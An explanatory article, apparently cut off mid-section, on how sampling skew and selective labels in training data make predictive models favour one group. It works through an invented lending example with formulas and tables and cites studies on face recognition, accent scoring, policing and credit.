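# Sampling bias in training data and the use of explainability tools to find models that favour a group

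## What sampling skew is and why it matters when models judge people

Sampling skew is any way of gathering training records that makes them differ systematically from the people a model will later judge. The records might come from a bank's closed accounts, a hospital's scans or a police database. If some people rarely appear in them, or appear mainly after something has gone wrong, a model trained on the records can treat one group better than another, even without data on who belongs to which group. Detecting this requires comparing errors between groups and using explainability tools, chiefly feature attribution methods, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. The best known of these methods is Shapley values.

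### Records, scores and thresholds

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown about a person from facts already on file. For example, an imaginary lender has 10,000 applicants, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and 10% of each group default. To predict who will default, the lender collects training records, one per past customer. Each record has inputs, such as income, years in the job and postcode, and a label, which is whether the customer later repaid or defaulted. Software then searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the inputs with as few mistakes as possible, and the lender applies that rule to new applicants, whose labels nobody knows yet.

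The rule usually gives a score, such as a 12% chance of default, and somebody has to turn that score into a yes or a no. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, separates the prediction ŷ = f(x), where x stands for the inputs, from the decision, which equals 1 when ŷ is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 15%, the lender refuses an applicant it scores at 16% and accepts one it scores at 14%. Fairly small distortions therefore matter, because if skewed training data moves a reliable person's score from 12% to 16%, the lender refuses them the loan.

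### Three kinds of skew

*Bayesian Sampling Bias Correction* (2020) defines sampling bias as a mismatch between the distribution of the training data and that of the population of interest. This mismatch can have several causes, which lead to different kinds of problems.

Under-representation means that a group has a smaller share of the training data than of the target population, while outcomes within the group appear in true proportion. For example, a speech recogniser may be trained mostly on city recordings and only a few rural ones, though the rural recordings are transcribed just as accurately.

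Differential sampling bias occurs when people with one outcome are more likely to enter the data than similar people in the same group with the other outcome. Suppose the lender took over its B customers from a smaller bank, which deleted the records of most repaid loans but kept every file that went to debt collectors. Of the 1,800 B customers who repaid, 1,200 were deleted, leaving 600 who repaid and 200 who defaulted. Defaults now make up a quarter of B's records when the true figure is a tenth, even though no record is false. A hospital can produce the same effect if one group's scans come from the cancer unit and another's from routine screening.

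According to *Bayesian Sampling Bias Correction*, having too few examples of a kind of person mostly makes a model's predictions about them more uncertain, whereas having too few examples of one label puts the decision boundary in the wrong place. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of disadvantaged groups from training sets, in some runs all of them, and then tested the models on untouched data. Under-representation led to less discrimination than fairness researchers usually suppose, which is some reason to worry less about scarcity alone.

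Selective labels arise when outcomes are known only for people selected by an earlier decision. For example, a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. This is the standard example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) and goes back to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Lenders likewise don't learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also found the problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

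According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on selective labels estimates whether the outcome will occur among people for whom a human had already predicted it. The lender's model therefore estimates default among people a loan officer had already judged safe, which its developer may mistake for an estimate of whether any given applicant will default. The skew can run in either direction. If loan officers had accepted only the safest B applicants, the B customers on file would look better than B applicants as a whole. Testing the model on the same selected people does not expose the problem, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that such tests can be highly misleading about fairness in particular.

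### Wrong labels and real differences

Two other things can make a group look worse in a file, and neither is a sampling problem.

Label bias means that the recorded outcome is wrong more often, or wrong in a different direction, for one group. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of arrest data, which is a skewed measure of who commits crime because police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods. Baumann describes a widely used American health algorithm whose designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs but used the cost of past care as a proxy for need. As a result, fewer Black patients got extra support. Adding more patients to the data would not have helped, because the label measured cost instead of need.

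The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, and it sometimes differs between groups. In the German credit data, a standard research dataset that Ceccon and colleagues use, 73% of people over 25 are good credit risks, compared with 58% of those aged 25 or under. Whether these rates in the data match the true base rates depends on how the collectors selected people and recorded outcomes.

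All of these can look the same in the data. Suppose an analyst sees that 25% of B's records in the lender's file are defaults. The 1,200 missing customers could explain it, but so could a complete file of 2,000 in which 200 people really defaulted and a clerk wrongly recorded another 300 late payers as defaulters, or one in which all 500 defaults were genuine. The right response is to recover or reweight the missing records in the first case, to correct the labels in the second, and in the third to accept that the difference is real and decide how a fair policy would treat it.

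### Why deleting the group column is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age, on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Researchers call leaving it out of a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". Ceccon and colleagues consider this ineffective, because other inputs usually still contain the information.

A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, from which someone could partly infer the protected attribute. A first name on a CV is a proxy for sex, and a person's browsing history can be one too, even if no single page in it would reveal much. Ceccon and colleagues measure how strong the proxies are by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining inputs. More accurate predictions mean stronger proxies.

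Suppose most of the lender's B customers live in a handful of postcodes. The repayers missing from the training file come from those postcodes, so the file shows a high default rate there. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on that file raises the risk score for anyone who lives there. The lender then refuses B applicants more often than equally reliable A applicants, even though the model never uses the "group" column. This is implicit group favouritism, in which a model makes systematically better decisions, or fewer harmful errors, for one group without being told who belongs to it.

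Deleting the column can also prevent the lender from comparing its errors across groups, because that comparison requires some record of who belongs to which group. The record can be kept separate from the model if necessary.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts people by what the model predicted and what happened. It has four cells because a yes-or-no prediction can be right in two ways or wrong in two ways. Below, the invented lender tests its model on 10,000 people with the same make-up as before, with nobody missing and every outcome known. "Flagged" means the model predicted a default.

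| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, flagged (true positive) | 560 | 150 |
| Defaulted, not flagged (false negative) | 240 | 50 |
| Repaid, flagged (false positive) | 360 | 360 |
| Repaid, not flagged (true negative) | 6,840 | 1,440 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. For A that is 360 out of 7,200, or 5%. For B it is 360 out of 1,800, or 20%. Because the raw counts are identical, a manager who looked only at them would miss that a reliable B customer is four times as likely to lose a loan. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, which is 30% for A and 25% for B. So the model is slightly better at catching B's defaulters, but it wrongly flags a much larger share of the B customers who would have paid.

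Overall, the model is right about 8,990 people in 10,000, but that figure mostly reflects its accuracy on group A, which makes up four fifths of the total. In group B, it is wrong about one person in five.

### What the errors cost people

Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an investigation, the false positives are people who have done nothing wrong and now have to prove it. Welfare offices, including Amsterdam's, have tried using models to choose whom to check. Baumann recounts how a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud did the most harm to low-income families and minorities, who faced wrongful accusations and ruinous debts. In American courts, a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated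 high-risk. If a flag leads to extra medical care, the people harmed are the false negatives, who are sick but aren't offered that care.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how an acceptable average can hide bad results for individual positions. It covers about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model scores their play from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 means "do not recommend", after which a human is unlikely to look at the application. The games contain no overt demographic information, and the vendor tries to remove bias from each model. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which American guidelines treat a gap as a possible sign of discrimination. But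 in about 11% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

Those are gaps in who gets recommended, not in error rates, because nobody in the study knows who would have done the job well. Sampling may have contributed to them, since each model takes its positive examples from at least 50 current employees in the role, whom the employer had already chosen. But Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this caused the disparities.

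The lender's decisions also shape the next round of training data, an effect Baumann discusses as a feedback loop. The lender finds out when it wrongly accepts someone who defaults, but it almost never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. Each time it refuses a B applicant who would have repaid, the next training file has one fewer good B customer. Unless someone intervenes, the model's next version has even less evidence that B customers are reliable.

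### From face analysis to accents

The best-known early audit concerned software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Researchers had already found in 2012 that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. Standard test sets made such gaps hard to see. One popular collection of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and a system praised for its 97.35% accuracy on that collection had no published breakdown of its results by race or sex.

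Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, checked two other benchmarks and found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin. They then built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they picked for their parliaments' balance of men and women and for their range of skin types. When they tested three commercial products on it, the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They reported results for all four combinations of sex and skin type, since looking at either alone would have obscured the gap. The audit tested finished products and did not examine the companies' training data, so it does not show that sampling skew caused the gap, although many people have drawn that conclusion.

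Eight years later, gaps remain in the September 2026 face-matching results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search their national database. In what the laboratory called a "limited set of circumstances", the false match rates were 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to the news site DIGIT. A UK Parliament committee has since written to the government about allegations that misidentification led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities.

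The newest case comes from a University of Washington study of how AI models score people in spoken interviews and tests, reported in *Accent bias* (Schlosser, November 2026). Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers even when everyone read the same script, so better answers cannot explain the higher scores.

Other evidence on speech is more mixed. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes major speech-to-text systems that make far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that advice from one speech model, LFM2-Audio, was 0.59 points less helpful to speakers with an Eastern European accent than to those with a Southern British one. In another model, Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap between accents was 0.14, and a separate ranking exercise found no accent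 significantly different from mainstream American English. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models and found them fairly robust to demographic factors, but much more sensitive to the language and the order of the answer options. So accent favouritism seems to depend a good deal on the model and the task.

Even a clear result, like the Washington study's, does not by itself show that sampling caused it. Nigerian English may be scarce in the training recordings, which would be under-representation. Or the recordings may be plentiful, but the human raters whose marks served as labels may have marked the accent down, which would be label bias. A model could also transcribe some words wrongly and then score the faulty transcript. Any of these could explain the finished models' scores, so telling them apart requires examining the training data, or changing it and training again.

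## How a skewed sample changes a model's predictions

A model with the smallest average error on skewed training records can still predict poorly for the people it is later used to assess, even when the software works as intended. Who is harmed, and how badly, depends on which records are missing and on how well group membership can be inferred from the inputs.

### A small group's weight in the average

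Suppose each record has an error score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and rises as the prediction gets worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, split the average of these scores by group. For two groups, it is:

R(f) = π_A R_A(f) + π_B R_B(f)

Here f is the rule, R_A(f) and R_B(f) are its average errors in groups A and B, and π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the records. For the invented lender, π_B would be 0.2 if the file were complete. With 1,200 of B's repayers missing, B has 800 of the 8,800 records, and π_B falls to 0.09. Most training software improves a rule in many small steps and weights the groups by these shares at every step, so a group with few records has little influence on the final rule.

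A sample skewed toward group A doesn't make predictions for group B worse if the inputs and outcome have the same relationship in both groups. If two applicants with the same income, job history and debts are equally likely to default whichever group they come from, the same rule gives the lowest error in both groups, however heavily each group is weighted. The model can then learn most of what it needs to know about B from A's records, but it has to extrapolate for B applicants whose inputs rarely occur in A.

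Now suppose that time in a job predicts default differently in the two groups. Among applicants who have been in their job for less than a year, 20% of group A default but only 10% of group B, perhaps because many B applicants do seasonal work but earn steadily. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it must give all of these applicants the same score, and under the usual measures of error the best score is their overall default rate. With an 80:20 split between A and B, that rate is 18%, which is 2 points too low for A and 8 points too high for B. If B's share shrinks to 2%, the score rises to 19.8% and B's error grows to nearly 10 points. Under-representation increases B's error, but even a proportional sample leaves B with the larger error because it is the smaller group.

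Wang and colleagues study the automatic scoring of written answers in a Californian science test. High-scoring answers by students still learning English made up less than 1% of all the answers in their data. A model therefore learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers. It may treat their phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge and give too low a score to an English learner who understands the science but words it differently. The model can also widen the gap between the two groups in the human markers' scores. Wang and colleagues show that this happens when the model wrongly raises fluent students to a high score more often than English learners, or wrongly lowers English learners from a high score more often than fluent students.

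A model can predict equally well for some groups even when they are scarce in its training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) continued training partly trained models on sets of equal size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Their chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any. But their skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source.

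A model converts an image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before giving an answer. How far apart groups were in this representation predicted which of them would benefit from a larger share of the training data better than the usual explanations did. It made no consistent difference whether a group had been scarce in the original training data, whether the model had started out weak on it, or whether it had few positive cases. The effect of distance can be seen in a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The model can do this without using colour, so it stays accurate on a colour that was rare in training. But it has to distinguish the digits themselves, and its accuracy on those below 5 drops sharply when they become rare. Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of this result. If two groups with the same outcome have nearly identical representations,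 changing their shares can't change the accuracy for either group by much more than it changes overall accuracy.

In the medical images studied, differences in equipment or camera angle usually separated groups more than age, sex or ethnicity did. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that underrepresentation alone led to less discrimination than researchers expected. But the groups were broad, so results for "white" and "non-white" patients are weak evidence about any particular ethnic group in the second category.

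### When one outcome goes missing

Differential sampling bias does more direct damage because it changes the outcome rate that the model learns. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this change, which can be derived in a few lines.

Take all the B customers with the same inputs, and let p be the share of them who default. Suppose a defaulter's record reaches the training file with probability s₁ and a repayer's with probability s₀. Out of N such customers, the file will contain about N × p × s₁ defaulters and N × (1 − p) × s₀ repayers. The default rate in the file is the number of defaulters divided by the total:

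s₁p / (s₁p + s₀(1 − p))

Dividing top and bottom by s₀, and writing D for s₁/s₀, gives:

learned risk = Dp / (Dp + 1 − p)

The sampling multiplies the odds of default by D. The odds are p/(1 − p), the number of defaulters per repayer. If D is 1, the learned risk equals the true risk. The formula applies when the model has enough data and is flexible enough to reproduce the default rates in its training file.

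In the lender's case, every defaulter in B stayed in the file but only a third of the repayers did, so D is 1 divided by 1/3, which is 3. The true odds of default in B are 200 to 1,800, or 1 to 9. In the file they are 200 to 600, or 1 to 3, so the model learns a default rate of 25% instead of 10%.

Suppose the lender now refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more. Group A's records are complete, so the lender refuses A applicants only if their true risk is at least 20%. For a B applicant, a predicted risk of 20% means learned odds of 1 to 4. Dividing by 3 gives true odds of 1 to 12, which is a risk of 1 in 13, so the lender refuses B applicants whose true risk is about 7.7% or more.

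| True risk of a B applicant | Risk the model learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | Accept |
| 5% | 13.6% | Accept |
| 7.7% | 20% | Refuse |
| 10% | 25% | Refuse |
| 20% | 42.9% | Refuse |

An A applicant with a true risk of 2%, 5% or 20% would get the same decision as the B applicant with that risk in the table. But every B applicant with a true risk from 7.7% to just under 20% is denied a loan that an equally risky A applicant would get.

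Losing records does not by itself have this effect. If the smaller bank had deleted two thirds of its B files at random, about 67 defaulters and 600 repayers would have remained, and the default rate would still have been 10%. Ravishankar and colleagues make the same distinction, and note that differential sampling bias can also arise without any deletion. A court that predicts reoffending with a model trained in another district, or on records from ten years ago, has the same problem if reoffending rates in that district or at that time differed from its own current rates.

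Credit analysts already use the formula for another purpose. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) describes how banks estimate default risks from past borrowers and then shift them to match the default rate they expect among current ones. A version for logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, dates to at least 1979. The shift preserves the order of the scores, so the riskier of two B applicants still gets the higher score. Analysts often judge a credit model by its AUC, which depends only on this order. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen repayer. Within group B, the AUC would be the same with D = 3 as with D = 1, even though D = 3 makes every B score too high. The order goes wrong only between groups. For example, with D = 3, a B applicant with a true risk of 8% gets a score of 20.7%, above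 an A applicant whose true risk is 20%.

The calculation so far treats the 1,200 deleted customers as a random selection of B's repayers. If the smaller bank had deleted its oldest files first, D would be larger for applicants who resemble the customers in those files and smaller for the rest. The average of D might still be 3, but no single correction would be right for every applicant.

Selection can shift the odds by nearly a factor of 3 in real records. Ravishankar and colleagues analysed 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion of illegal weapon possession. Judging by the place and circumstances, 4.8% of the stops had at least a 10% chance of turning up a weapon, and these stops accounted for 46% of the weapons found. In the large subgroup they examined, the odds that a stopped person was Black were 2.675 times as high among all stops as among those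 that met the 10% threshold. The outcome here is the person's race, not an offence, and the stops that met the threshold still reflect where the police chose to patrol, so the figure doesn't measure the error of any model that police used.

### Who bears the error

The table for B assumed that the model could tell, at least indirectly, who belonged to B. Without any such hint, the same missing records do a different kind of harm. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain why with a standard rule of probability:

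p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x), summed over the groups a

In the lender's case, y is default, x is the applicant's inputs and a is the applicant's group. The risk of default at x is the average of the groups' risks at x, each weighted by the chance that an applicant with those inputs belongs to that group.

If no input is related to group membership, the weights are the same for everybody. The lender's file has 800 defaults among 8,000 A records and 200 among 800 B records, for a total of 1,000 defaults in 8,800 records, or 11.4%. The average predicted risk in each group is then 11.4% instead of 10%. With the threshold at 20%, the lender starts refusing people at a true risk of 17.8%, which means refusing some good customers, but this affects both groups equally.

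If the inputs fully identify the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group. The average prediction then stays at 10% for A and becomes 25% for B, and all of the error is in the predictions for B.

Most real inputs partly indicate which group an applicant belongs to. Suppose a postcode has 1,000 applicants, 800 of them from B, and the usual 10% default rate in both groups. The file for this postcode has 80 defaulters and 240 repayers from B, and 20 defaulters and 180 repayers from A. Defaults make up 100 of the 520 records, so a model that uses only the postcode learns an inflated risk of 19.2% for everyone who lives there, including the 200 applicants from A. In a postcode where only 50 of the 1,000 applicants are from B, the learned risk is 10.3%, so the B residents are barely affected. A proxy therefore concentrates the error on people whose inputs are typical of B, including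 some who belong to A.

A diagnostic model could learn a different rule for each racial group from chest X-rays, even when it isn't given patients' race, because the images can reveal it. Jones and Glocker trained models to predict patients' characteristics from medical images and measured them by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Models predicting sex scored only 0.64 on photographs of the retina but up to 0.99 on chest X-rays. Models predicting from chest X-rays whether a patient was white scored about 0.94 to 0.95. When Jones and Glocker deliberately corrupted one group's labels, performance for that group fell most where the group was easiest to identify from the images.

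The form of the model also matters. Ravishankar and colleagues took records of people arrested in Florida and inflated the reoffending rate of white women only. A logistic regression with separate terms for sex and race, but none for their combination, couldn't reproduce an error confined to white women. It spread a smaller error over all women and all white people. Once they added a term for white women, the model reproduced the error in that group alone. A more flexible model is usually more accurate, but it can also reproduce a fault in the data more precisely.

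### Outcomes nobody observed

With selective labels, the missing repayment records never existed, unlike the ones the lender deleted, because an applicant who never got a loan had no chance to repay it. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

Developers can rarely measure how large the problem is, but one lender collected the data to do so. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these with 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the usual way. Of the usual loans, 39% went bad, meaning that the customer fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of the random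 ones. A developer who looked only at past customers could not have known that the typical applicant was so much riskier.

Testing a lending model on past customers hides the effect of a skewed sample. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, about 1.4% of the loans a model approved appeared to be bad when it was tested on accepted applicants. When it was tested on a representative sample of new applicants, the figure was about 21%.

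The model's errors depend on how the earlier decisions were made. If a lender decided only on inputs that are in the file, then among people with the same inputs, knowing who was accepted doesn't help predict repayment. In the earlier formula, D is 1 for every kind of applicant the lender sometimes accepted. For the kinds it always refused, the model has no repayment data and must extrapolate. If a loan officer also used information that never reached the file, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt, accepted applicants differ from refused ones with the same recorded inputs, and D is no longer 1. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated both situations and found that models trained on accepted applicants did worse than fully informed ones in each. In practice, a lender often can't tell which situation it is in.

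*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that prejudiced decisions can produce a model that favours the group they were prejudiced against. Its main example is police searches, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose two groups each contain 100 pedestrians whose other recorded details are identical. In each group, 20 people act nervously, which isn't recorded, and 10 of them carry contraband, as do 4 of the other 80. If an officer searches only the nervous members of the first group, 10 of the 20 searches find contraband, and a model trained on them predicts a 50% chance for that group. If the officer is prejudiced against the second group and searches all 100 of its members, 14 searches find contraband, and the model predicts 14%. The model therefore rates the second group as safer, although both groups carry contraband at the same rate. Rambachan and Roth call this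 "bias reversal". By the same logic, a model might favour B if loan officers had demanded stronger unrecorded evidence from B applicants than from A applicants.

The result depends on how the developer sets up the task. If the model learns to predict whether the officer searched someone, rather than what the search found, it predicts 100% for the group that the officer was prejudiced against and 20% for the other. If the developer instead counts everyone who wasn't searched as innocent, the rates become 14% and 10%, so the model again leans against the same group as the officer, but much less. Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers honestly record what they find. Knowing that past decisions were biased against a group is therefore not enough to say which way a model will lean.

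The presence of selective labels does not prove that they caused a gap. American tax officials learn whether someone underreported tax only if they audit them. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, addressed this problem by using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. They estimated that the tax service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not know anyone's race. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low earners. Elzayn and colleagues traced the gap in this group largely to the service's policy of looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of the largest sums of unpaid tax. The random audits allowed them to separate the effect of that policy from the effects of selection.

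### How decisions shape the next training file

When a lender retrains its model every year, this year's refusals limit whose outcomes it can learn from next year. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a cycle in which the lender deploys a model, applicants respond to it, and the lender trains the next model on outcomes from only the applicants it accepted.

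For the invented lender, this leaves part of the original mistake uncorrected. B applicants with a true risk below 7.7% get loans, and as they repay, the model's estimates for people like them should improve. The lender wrongly refuses B applicants with a true risk between 7.7% and 20%, so it collects no new evidence about them. A simple model might lower its risk estimates for this group based on repayments by safer B customers, but the lender would have no outcomes to check those estimates against.

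Retraining can even move a model's predictions further from the truth. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a population in which everyone would repay. One type of applicant makes up 90% of the population and another makes up 10%. The model has one parameter, which ranges from zero to a maximum. At zero, the model treats both types alike and the lender accepts everyone. At any higher value, it favours the smaller type and the lender refuses the larger one. With full information, the best value is zero. But if the lender starts even slightly above zero, only the smaller type gets loans. They all repay, and retraining on their records pushes the parameter to its maximum. The model then assigns the larger type the highest risk of default that its form allows, even though all of them would repay.

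This is an extreme case designed for a proof, and its model is so rigid that favourable evidence about one type counts against the other. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a more realistic lending market, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Retraining only on accepted applicants again led to a different model from the one full information would have produced. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, probably because those rounds excluded mostly the same people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise proves that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes don't guarantee fair decisions over time.

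Policing can produce a stronger loop, because officers find crime where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer covering two areas, using an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each area. Each day, a ball is drawn to decide where the officer goes, then put back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

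If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn model doesn't reliably split patrols equally. Each area's share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on how many balls the urn held for each area at the start. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, although a proportional split would be about 48 to 52. Ensign and colleagues assume that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both areas, so the loop doesn't require a prejudiced officer or a false record.

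Crimes that residents report weaken the effect because they enter the data wherever officers patrol. In the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, if these reports carry 10% of the weight and crimes that officers discover carry 90%, the area with the 10% crime rate gets about 38% of patrols. If the two carry equal weight, it gets 46%, close to the 48% that would be proportional to its crime rate. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally willing to call the police.

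Not every feedback loop escalates like this. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of accepting applicants and retraining the model. The model trained only on accepted applicants gradually improved as its training data grew, but it never performed as well as a model that was also given the outcomes refused applicants would have had.

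## Check how the training data were gathered

The hypothetical lender could have found the fault before training a model by comparing the 25% default rate in B's records with a reliable outside figure of 10%. For that comparison, it would have to decide which people the outside figure should describe and know how its own records got into the file.

### Name the people the model will judge

The lender will use its model on next year's applicants, not on its past customers or the country's residents. If group B makes up 12% of residents but 20% of applicants, a training set with 12% of its records from B matches the census but under-represents B relative to the applicants.

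Poorly gathered training data have affected patients. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, describe early heart-risk tools in Britain, some derived from the Framingham Risk Score. The tools' developers relied largely on populations without the ethnic mix of today's British patients. When researchers tested the tools on White European, South Asian and Black British patients, the predicted risks fitted some groups better than others. The developers of two newer tools, QRISK3 and QR4, added ethnicity and deprivation as inputs and checked the fit in each group, but Zhao and colleagues still warn against concluding that the problem has gone away.

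### Write down how a person enters the file

A customer enters the lender's file by applying for a loan, getting a loan officer's approval, taking the money, and either repaying or defaulting. A bank then has to keep the record, and for B customers the smaller bank also has to hand it over. At each step, the lender should ask who drops out, and whether they belong mostly to one group or had mostly one outcome. The loan officer's decision produces selective labels. The smaller bank's habit of deleting repaid loans produces differential sampling bias, which the lender could probably have discovered by phoning whoever ran that bank's archive.

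Timing can cause the same problem even when no records are deleted. Suppose the lender's data include only closed loans. A five-year loan can close through default in its first year, but a customer who pays on schedule takes five years to close it. Of 100 such loans made last year, perhaps 4 have defaulted and none has been repaid in full, so every closed loan from that year is a default. If most B customers joined recently, B's default rate will look much higher than it is.

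According to Zhao and colleagues' review of 108 studies, people appear in data from wearable devices and health apps only if they own the device, have a stable connection and keep using it. Younger, urban and better-off people meet these conditions more often, while the patients who most need care are often the most likely to be missing.

Hospital records also show a patient as diabetic only after a doctor has diagnosed the disease. In poorer countries, doctors often miss diabetes or document it only once it is advanced. The records may well include undiagnosed diabetics labelled as healthy, which is label bias. Checking each step of data collection helps to separate this problem from sampling bias, which affects who is included in the data.

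### Compare shares, then outcome rates

Most people start by comparing each group's share of the file with its share of the target population. It's a reasonable start, but it can't distinguish a harmless loss of records from a harmful one. Here are four versions of the lender's file, all with the same 8,000 complete records for group A:

| Group B's records | Number | B's share of the file | B's default rate |
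|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 1,200 deleted at random | 800 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1,200 repayers deleted | 800 | 9.1% | 25% |
| 1,200 repayers deleted, the rest counted 2.5 times each | 2,000 | 20% | 25% |

B's share falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but only in the third does the model learn that B customers are bad risks. In the last row, the lender has tried to correct the low share by counting each remaining B record two and a half times, which fully restores B's share but leaves the harm unchanged.

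So the lender also has to compare outcome rates within each group. If the outside figure is right, dividing the odds of default in the file by the odds outside it gives D, which is 3 for B and 1 for A. D can differ between kinds of applicant, so the comparison is worth repeating within income bands or postcodes that have enough records.

This check needs enough records to rule out chance. If 10% of B customers really default, a random sample of 800 will show a rate between about 8% and 12% 95% of the time, so chance can't explain a rate of 25%. With only 20 records, chance would produce a rate of 20% or more about 13% of the time.

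A census can supply group shares but not default rates. The lender needs something like a credit register covering all loans, the smaller bank's old accounts, or a random sample for those. The loans that Monedo approved at random and the American tax service's random audits provided such samples. The outside source must also define the outcome in the same way. If the register counts a loan as defaulted after three missed payments and the lender waits for six, the rates will differ even when no records are missing.

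### Three measures that need only the file

Developers often have no good outside source. For these cases, Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile of three numbers, which developers can calculate from the training data alone if each record includes the person's group. The formulas below use the lender's groups, where A is the historically advantaged one.

**Representation difference** is the gap between the groups' shares:

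RD = Pr(A) − Pr(B)

An RD of zero means equal numbers of records from A and B, and a positive value means more from A. The lender's complete file has an RD of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the skewed file has an RD of 0.82. Neither number means much alone, since 0.60 is right for this lender but would be alarming for one whose applicants were half A and half B. Ceccon and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold based on the group's prevalence in the target population, so the lender still needs outside data. RD measures only each group's share of the records, so it is the same for the second and third rows of the table.

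**Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. The developer trains a model on part of the file and calculates its AUC on the rest, in two ways:

ΔwAUC = AUC(A) − AUC(B)

ΔxAUC = xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A)

SD = (ΔwAUC + ΔxAUC) / 2

AUC(A) compares repayers and defaulters who both belong to A. xAUC(A, B) is the probability that a random repayer from A gets a lower risk score than a random defaulter from B, and xAUC(B, A) swaps the groups. A high positive SD means the model ranks people more reliably when the comparison favours A. The idea is that wrong labels in B's records make B's repayers and defaulters harder to tell apart.

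Missing records can raise SD too. Suppose half the applicants in each group have a true default risk of 4% and the other half 16%. With complete records, SD is zero. Now delete two thirds of B's repayers, 1,200 records, at random. If the inputs reveal who belongs to B, the model learns risks of 11.1% and 36.4% for B's two halves. It still ranks people equally well within each group, so ΔwAUC stays at zero. But a repayer from A now gets a lower score than a defaulter from B 91% of the time, while a repayer from B gets a lower score than a defaulter from A only 43% of the time. SD rises to 0.24, although every label in the file is correct. If the inputs don't reveal the group at all, SD stays at zero even with those records missing.

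Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into datasets and found that each measure mostly responded to the fault it was designed to detect. However, they removed members of a group regardless of outcome, so they did not test the lender's kind of fault.

**Proxy strength** is the AUC of a second model, h, which predicts the protected attribute from the other inputs:

sAUC = AUC(h)

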